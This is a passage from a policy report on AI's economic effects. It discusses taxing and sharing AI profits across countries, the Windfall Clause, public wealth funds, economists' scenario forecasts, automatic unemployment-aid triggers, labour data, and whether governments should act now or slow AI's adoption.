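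Companies can also put the data centers themselves in another country. Suppose two neighboring countries each host half of a group of data centers that make $10 billion a year in profit. If both tax the profit at 30%, each collects $1.5 billion. If one cuts its rate to 20% and attracts nine tenths of the data centers, it collects $1.8 billion and its neighbor collects $300 million. The neighbor then cuts its rate to 20% too, the data centers spread out again, and each country collects $1 billion. Both would have been better off at 30%, but neither could trust the other to keep that rate.

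Seth Benzell and Victor Ye's early study, *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (2024), includes policy responses. Growiec and colleagues cite it for the point that a universal basic income would probably need international coordination, because owners would otherwise have a reason to move their capital abroad. Coordination would also make universal basic capital more effective.

Poor countries might lose capital even if nobody taxed it. Cristian Alonso and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) modeled this in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (2020). Robots that replace workers are most profitable where wages are high, so in the model investment flows from a developing country to a rich one, and the developing country's GDP falls for a time.

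### Would a minimum tax stop this?

In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a 15% minimum tax on the profits of companies with revenue above €750 million. If a company pays only 5% on the profits it books in a tax haven, other governments can collect the remaining ten percentage points. This would keep the two neighbors in the example from competing their rates down to zero.

The agreement is weakest for American companies, which matter most here. In January 2026 its members exempted groups with American parent companies from the rules that let other governments tax profits booked elsewhere. A country can still tax an American company's local profits at 15%, so joining is worthwhile for any country that hosts data centers.

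Even then, the tax exempts profit equal to a percentage of a company's payroll and physical assets, eventually 5% a year. A data center worth $10 billion would then exempt $500 million of profit a year. The exemption does little harm when it covers only a normal return, but it favors an industry that relies heavily on buildings and machines.

The more basic limitation is that the money goes mainly to countries where companies book profits or have their headquarters. The Philippines would collect nothing from an AI company that answers American calls from computers in Texas. Members of the United Nations are negotiating a tax convention that includes rules for services sold across borders, and aim to finish it in 2027. The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025. A treaty could still help its members tax the services they buy, but it could not give them a share of the profits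 American companies make from American customers.

### Owning what the companies need

Governments have more bargaining power when they control things that AI companies need and can't easily get elsewhere. In August, the Labour MP Liam Byrne (2026) proposed in *A Piece of the Machine* that Britain create a National AI Dividend Fund. This permanent public wealth fund would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help create private value.

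Britain has at least 500 data centers, and another 315 projects have applied for grid connections, though some applications are probably speculative or duplicates. Byrne says Microsoft has been offered grid connection dates as late as 2033. In a second article, *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall* (Byrne, 2026), he says the state also supplies planning permission, publicly funded research, government contracts and public datasets.

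Grid connections are the strongest part of this argument. Suppose connecting in 2028 instead of 2033 would earn a data center an extra £200 million a year for five years, beyond the return its investors need. The company should be willing to give up shares worth up to about £1 billion for the earlier connection. But if it could connect in Norway in 2029, Britain would be saving it only one year, so it should give up no more than about £200 million. Oil companies have to drill where the oil is, whereas a data center can often go wherever the terms are better. The government would also have to avoid making connections scarce in order to sell them.

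Byrne also has a political motive. In polling by King's College London, 65% of the British public thought that AI's economic benefits would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7% thought society would share them fairly. He fears that workers who expect nothing from AI will be slow to adopt it. Britain would then lose some of the potential gain, which research cited by the IMF estimates at 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points of total factor productivity growth a year.

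Byrne would build on the Sovereign AI Fund, which the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), described as a £500 million venture capital fund that buys shares in British AI companies. The government has since added £60 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The total is about £8 per resident, so the fund would have to grow enormously before it could pay a noticeable dividend.

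*Who owns the future?* (Darling, 2026) reports that more than a third of the companies backed by the British government's flagship AI fund are American-owned. American ownership need not reduce the public's return, because a share pays the same whoever owns the rest of the company. But it weakens the claim that such investments make Britain less dependent on the United States.

In the Growiec model, the owners of physical capital eventually receive nearly all income under full automation, which suggests that a country could benefit from owning data centers. A government can keep the land and the power connection and rent them out, since they last much longer than AI chips. The chips lose much of their value within a few years, so a government that bought them could be left with obsolete equipment.

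### Buying shares abroad

The Growiec model leaves out residents' income from foreign assets, which could replace some of what a country loses. A government or pension fund can buy shares in American AI companies, chip makers or the whole world stock market without anyone's permission. Like the American stakes discussed earlier, these shares would work partly as insurance.

The difficulty is finding enough savings. If AI took a quarter of the Philippine outsourcing industry's revenue, or $10 billion a year, replacing it from a fund that paid out 4% annually would require $250 billion, about half of the country's annual GDP. Rich countries with large pension funds can insure themselves this way, but few of the countries that most need the insurance can afford it.

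### Is cheap AI enough?

A country can benefit from AI it doesn't own, just as it benefits from medicines it doesn't make. If competition keeps prices low, most of the gain goes to users, and a town with no lawyer or specialist doctor may gain more from cheap expertise than London does. Countries that export little office work would have less to lose. An International Labour Organization paper that Revelio Labs cites found that the jobs most exposed to automation make up a small share of employment in lower-income countries. But these are disproportionately the entry-level office jobs that have given women and young people a way into steady work.

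Low prices for AI don't guarantee that countries will gain equally from it. In *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), IMF economists led by Eugenio Cerutti estimated that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. The gap comes from differences in the kinds of work people do, in how prepared countries are to use AI, and in access to the technology. Better preparation and access would narrow the gap but probably not close it. Investing in electricity, internet access and schooling is still the safest choice for most poor countries, because these are useful whatever happens to AI.

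### Could companies promise to share the gains?

AI companies could also agree to share their profits with the world before they know whether they will be rich. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed this in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), a report from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. A company that signed would bind itself to give away part of any profits so large that they amounted to a noticeable share of the world's output. In the report's example, the rates work like tax brackets:

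| Part of the company's annual profit, as a share of world output | Share it gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

If a company made a profit of $5 trillion in a year when world output was $268 trillion, it would owe about $488 billion. Divided among ten billion people, that is $49 each, so the money would do far more good if it went to the poorest. At today's world output, a company would owe nothing until its profit reached roughly $120 billion, and it would owe less than $1 billion on a profit of $200 billion.

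O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing would cost companies little, because such profits are unlikely, and would earn them goodwill from governments, the public and their own staff. They also think American corporate law would allow it. The low cost is also a weakness, because the promise becomes expensive only once the company is powerful enough to resist keeping it. A company could also avoid large profits on paper by reinvesting everything, as many AI companies already do.

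No leading AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. OpenAI came closest in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In its October 2025 restructuring, it removed the caps and instead gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26%. That stake may end up being worth more than the original promise, but the change shows how easily a company can revise a commitment when the intended beneficiaries have no legal power to enforce it.

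Equal Right, a group that campaigns for a worldwide basic income, proposes a global version of Bernie Sanders's fund in *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All*, arguing that AI's training data and its effects on jobs are both international. If the $7 trillion in shares that Sanders wants for Americans went to everyone in the world instead, a 5% payout would come to about $43 a person each year. That is two weeks' income for someone living on $3 a day, but the American government would have to send more than 95% of the money abroad.

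## Should governments act now or wait?

A company that signed a Windfall Clause would commit to sharing extremely large profits before it knew whether it would earn them. Governments could similarly pass laws now that take effect only if many people lose their income because of AI. They could also wait until they know how AI affects jobs and pay.

### The case for waiting

A government that waits can aim its help at the people who turn out to need it, which Dynan and colleagues count as an important advantage. If AI replaces call-center staff but not lawyers, the money can go to call-center staff. Waiting also means the government has spent nothing if AI changes little.

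Economists can't yet say which jobs will shrink. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists which occupations would grow by 2030, and their answers were unrelated to a standard measure of how exposed each occupation is to AI. Governments that set up a retraining program for threatened occupations would have to guess which occupations to include.

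Early measures can also do harm. Economists in the same survey forecast the effects of a basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult, funded by a 15% value-added tax. The median forecast was that GDP growth would not change, but that labor force participation would fall by 2 percentage points by 2030, which means about 5.5 million fewer people working or looking for work. This would matter little if AI had already taken their jobs, but otherwise employers would be short of workers.

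In 1964, after several years of public worry about automation, the US Congress set up a national commission on the subject. By the time it reported in 1966, unemployment was below 4%. The commission still recommended a guaranteed minimum income and public jobs for people who couldn't find work. Congress adopted neither on that scale, and automation did not cause the mass unemployment people had feared.

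### How wide is the uncertainty?

Karger and colleagues described three scenarios for AI capability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, the economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. The table shows their median forecasts for 2050.

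| | Recent figure | 2050, all things considered | 2050, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labor force participation | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% |
| Labor share | 55.5% | 50% | 45% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |
| Median household income | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

These medians are very uncertain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, gives 80% ranges for the rapid scenario in 2050 of 1% to 7% for annual growth and 45.5% to 61% for participation. The survey closed in February 2026, before most of the rise in AI's score on freelance projects, so economists might now consider the rapid scenario more likely.

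Karger and colleagues also found that the economists disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. This weakens the case for waiting, because watching AI improve won't settle the disagreement, and the economic data that could settle it will come later.

Korinek and colleagues' model produces an even wider range of outcomes by 2030, depending mostly on how much work AI can do, how widely firms use it, and how hard it is for displaced workers to switch occupations.

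| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

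The scenarios have no probabilities attached. In an August 2026 survey of 10,980 American adults, the median answers implied something close to the substantial scenario. The scenarios and the survey both come from an institute that belongs to Anthropic, which benefits if people expect AI to matter. But the modest scenario is close to the forecasts of the best-known AI skeptics among economists, so the range isn't tilted toward dramatic outcomes.

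All three scenarios start from the same mid-2026 data and diverge almost entirely after 2027. The small effects on jobs so far are therefore consistent with both a future in which AI changes little and the first stage of a very large change.

### The case for acting

Dynan and colleagues point out that economists need time to collect and analyze data, and politicians need more time to agree on a response. Much of the policy debate about the China trade shock came after the damage had set in. AI could leave even less time. Korinek and colleagues think it may become clear within a year or two which path the economy is on, though Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) notes that other economic shocks could obscure the early signs. If the evidence became convincing in mid-2028 and Congress took eighteen months to act, a law would pass in 2030, after most of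 the job losses in the extreme scenario.

Waiting could also make some reforms impossible. Dynan and colleagues warn that if the gains go mainly to a small group of owners, those owners may be strong enough to block reform by the time everyone can see what has happened. In the extreme scenario, capital income in 2030 is 81% higher than it would have been without AI, so owners would have more to protect and more money to spend on lobbying and other ways of protecting it. This argument is much stronger for capital taxes and public ownership than for unemployment benefits, which Congress has often extended during crises.

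People who disagree about how much AI will change the economy can still agree that governments should prepare. In July 2026, more than 200 economists, executives and researchers urged policymakers to study AI's likely effects and build guardrails before a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). They included Daron Acemoglu, whose estimates of AI's near-term effect on productivity are among the lowest.

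According to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026), Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark argues that growth on the scale of the extreme scenario would give governments options "unimaginable today". Governments would then have enough money, which is a reason not to raise large sums now. But even with that money, they couldn't quickly set up a working benefits office or pass a law that owners had already blocked.

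### Starting small

Dynan and colleagues suggest a middle course, in which governments start small programs that would be useful in several futures and expand them if one of the worse futures arrives. Their examples are a modernized Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) program and modest public purchases of shares.

If modest help for workers proved unnecessary, the government would have wasted little money. In 2021, the last full year before Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) lapsed, Congress gave the program $633.6 million and it served 107,454 people, according to The Center Square. That is about $5,900 per person. A revived program twice that size would cost about 0.004% of GDP. Elmendorf told the same outlet that he would put training and job placement first, for people who lose their jobs for any reason, because the country has needed better versions of both for decades.

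Expanding a program like Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) would be harder than starting one. In the job-loss scenario from Dynan and colleagues, 3 million more people are out of work at any given time, which is 28 times as many as TAA served in 2021. A program that relies on caseworkers can't grow that much in a few months.

Small share purchases would achieve less. A $100 billion fund that paid out 4% a year would give each American about $12 a year. To make the payments large enough to matter, Congress would have to expand the fund just when owners had most reason to resist. A law that expanded the fund automatically would settle that dispute in advance. It might also be easier to pass, since anyone who thinks AI is overrated should expect the expansion never to happen.

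### How would an automatic trigger work?

Dynan and colleagues propose such triggers for both programs. A form of TAA could start if unemployment stayed above a set level, and share purchases could start if capital's share of income stayed above one. They don't suggest numbers, so this report uses an example rule in which the aid begins when unemployment averages at least 6% over three months. The table shows how that rule would apply in the model's scenarios for 2030 and in two past recessions.

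| Case | Unemployment | Does the aid start? | Is that the right result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest scenario | 3.9% | No | Yes |
| Substantial scenario | 4.6% | No | Doubtful, since cognitive employment is down 3.9% |
| Extreme scenario | 11.9% | Yes | Yes |
| Extreme scenario, if pay adjusts at once | 3.1% | No | No, since cognitive workers' pay is 42% lower |
| After the 2008 financial crisis | Almost 10% | Yes | Not if the aid is only for AI |
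| Covid-19 recession | About 8% | Yes | Not if the aid is only for AI |

The fourth row is the most worrying. If employers can cut pay quickly, cognitive workers keep their jobs at much lower wages, and unemployment ends up below its normal level, so no unemployment threshold would detect the problem.

Lowering the threshold would cause false alarms. Unemployment was already about 4.5% in late 2025, so a threshold low enough to catch the substantial scenario would have started the aid then. A rule based on rising unemployment has a similar problem. The economist Claudia Sahm's indicator signals a recession when unemployment rises half a percentage point above the previous year's low. It did so in the summer of 2024, and no recession followed.

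Even when the rule works, help arrives late. Suppose unemployment is 4.5% in December and AI then raises it by half a point a month. Unemployment reaches 6% in March, but the three-month average doesn't reach 6% until April, and the government publishes April's figure in early May. If officials need six months to set up the program, the first payments go out in November. A worker laid off in January would have used up their 26 weeks of ordinary benefits in July.

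People who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed. In the capital-wins scenario from Dynan and colleagues, unemployment rises by 2 percentage points over thirty years and participation falls by 4. If unemployment started at 4.4% and rose steadily, it would take 24 years to reach 6%, and by then nearly 9 million people would have left the labor force. The employment rate among people aged 25 to 54 would be a better indicator, because its denominator includes people who have given up looking and it is less affected by aging.

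The United States already has an automatic trigger for unemployment aid. Its Extended Benefits program, created in 1970, adds weeks of benefits when a state's unemployment is high and has risen compared with previous years. After the financial crisis, unemployment stayed high but stopped rising, so the extra benefits were about to end in many states. In 2010 Congress kept them going by letting states compare their unemployment with an earlier year. AI could also cause lasting unemployment, so a trigger for AI should not require the rate to keep rising.

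A recession would be less likely to set off a trigger based on capital's share of income, because profits usually fall in recessions. But the law would have to specify how to measure that share. Korinek and colleagues start with a capital share of 40%, which reaches 43.9% in the substantial scenario. The figures that Karger and colleagues use imply that the share is already about 44.5%. A threshold of 43% would start share purchases immediately on Karger and colleagues' measure, but only around 2030 on Korinek and colleagues' measure.

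Congress can also cancel a trigger. From 2003 it repeatedly blocked automatic cuts to what Medicare pays doctors, and in 2015 it repealed the formula that caused them. AI's owners would have the same incentive to lobby against automatic share purchases as doctors had to lobby against the cuts. False alarms matter less for aid open to anyone who loses a job, since people need help in an ordinary recession too. Triggers therefore suit unemployment benefits and training better than they suit policies aimed at AI's owners.

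### Better data and faster payments

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes different policies for different levels of disruption. At 10% unemployment, it would expand unemployment insurance and add help for particular industries. At unprecedented levels, it would consider basic income and public shareholdings. As Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* notes, these steps depend on better economic measurement, because officials have to know which level the disruption has reached.

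The main American bill on this is the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat. It would require large companies to report layoffs caused by AI and jobs they left unfilled because of it. The Center Square reported in July 2026 that the bill had been stuck in a Senate committee since November 2025, and it still appears to be there. Elmendorf favors collecting more data but doubts that anyone can reliably separate jobs lost to AI from other job losses.

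New York's experience supports that doubt. Since March 2025, the state's form for announcing mass layoffs has included a box for employers to tick if automation was a cause. By early 2026, companies had filed well over a hundred notices, and reportedly none of them had ticked the box.

Detailed pay records would be a better source on AI's effects on work than employers' own explanations. States already collect records of every worker's pay each quarter to run unemployment insurance, but most don't record occupation or hours. If they did, researchers could see whether accountants' pay was falling or firms had stopped hiring junior programmers, and compare firms that use AI heavily with those that don't. Danish researchers have done this kind of work because Denmark's records are more detailed. Collecting the extra information would burden small employers, but the information would be useful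 even if AI had little effect.

Governments also need to be able to pay people quickly. In March 2020, Congress passed a $2 trillion relief law two weeks after the president declared an emergency, so it can act fast when everyone agrees on the cause. The tax authority began depositing payments of up to $1,200 within three weeks, because it only needed to know people's incomes and bank details. Unemployment benefits were harder to increase because many state computer systems couldn't calculate a percentage of each worker's old pay. Congress instead added a flat $600 a week, which left many people with more than they had earned at work. The Government Accountability Office later estimated that $100 billion to $135 billion of pandemic unemployment benefits was lost to fraud.

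Congress set aside $2 billion in 2021 to improve these systems and took back half of it in 2023. Wage insurance would demand more of them, because officials would need to know both the old wage and the new one. The plan Karger and colleagues asked economists about, which would replace 75% of lost pay for up to 18 months, would also demand more of them. Of the economists, 62% supported the plan, although the median economist expected it to have no effect on growth or participation.

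### Would slowing AI down help?

Fewer people would lose their jobs in a slower transition. Suppose AI eliminates 300,000 of an occupation's million jobs, and 30,000 people retire from it each year. Over ten years, retirements would account for the whole decline. Over three years, they would account for 90,000 jobs, and employers would have to lay off 210,000 people.

Dynan and colleagues note that some supporters of taxes on AI want to slow its progress for this reason. Anthropic suggests that if AI became a general substitute for human labor, governments could give firms incentives to displace workers gradually. The AI Futures Project's permit auction would go much further. According to Windfall Trust, Seb Krier of Google DeepMind considers the plan's central control over computing too heavy-handed. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI approvingly calls it the most accelerationist plan yet set out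 in detail, since it would still allow extraordinary growth.

Delay could be expensive. If a policy held back the extreme scenario by a year, GDP at the start of 2030 would be about 16% above its no-AI level instead of 32%. The loss would be an eighth of that year's output, whereas restoring the total pay of cognitive occupations would take about 9% of GDP. Compensating workers would therefore cost less than delaying AI, provided the government actually paid them. Delay looks better when growth is weak. In one version of the model, AI replaces workers quickly but adds only 7.2% to GDP, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the gain.

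If one country slowed AI while others didn't, it would lose business to them, and its people would wait longer for useful products. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal. One example they give is resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

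They also expect much of the slowing to happen by itself, because AI will keep improving quickly but people and organizations will change more slowly. AI may discover drugs faster, for instance, but clinical trials still take years. The extreme scenario requires firms to go from using AI for about 10% of the work it can do in mid-2026 to 60% by 2030. Earlier technologies such as electricity and the personal computer took decades to raise productivity, which was the main reason Karger's economists gave for expecting only modest growth. Still, a new company built around AI has nothing to reorganize, so it could take customers from slower firms before they adapt.

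Kapoor and colleagues still want serious reform of institutions, and they call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm from AI, the most neglected defense. They are writing about AI's risks in general, but the point applies well to unemployment offices. Slow adoption gives governments more time, but governments are among the slowest organizations to change.

### What had legislatures done by December 2026?

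Congress appears to have passed no law specifically about jobs lost to AI, and it has not revived TAA. Karger and colleagues asked economists how likely each of six policies was to become law by the end of 2026. The highest median estimate was 15%, for a large federal program to speed up AI research, and the median for retraining support was 10%. None of the six seems to have passed.

Elmendorf said in July that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with how AI would affect federal taxes and spending, and called Congress "definitely behind". American states have moved mainly on data centers, and New York's layoff form is a rare attempt to measure AI's effect on jobs. No national legislature seems to have adopted a trigger tied to AI's economic effects. The Hawley-Warner bill and the AI tax bills will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them.
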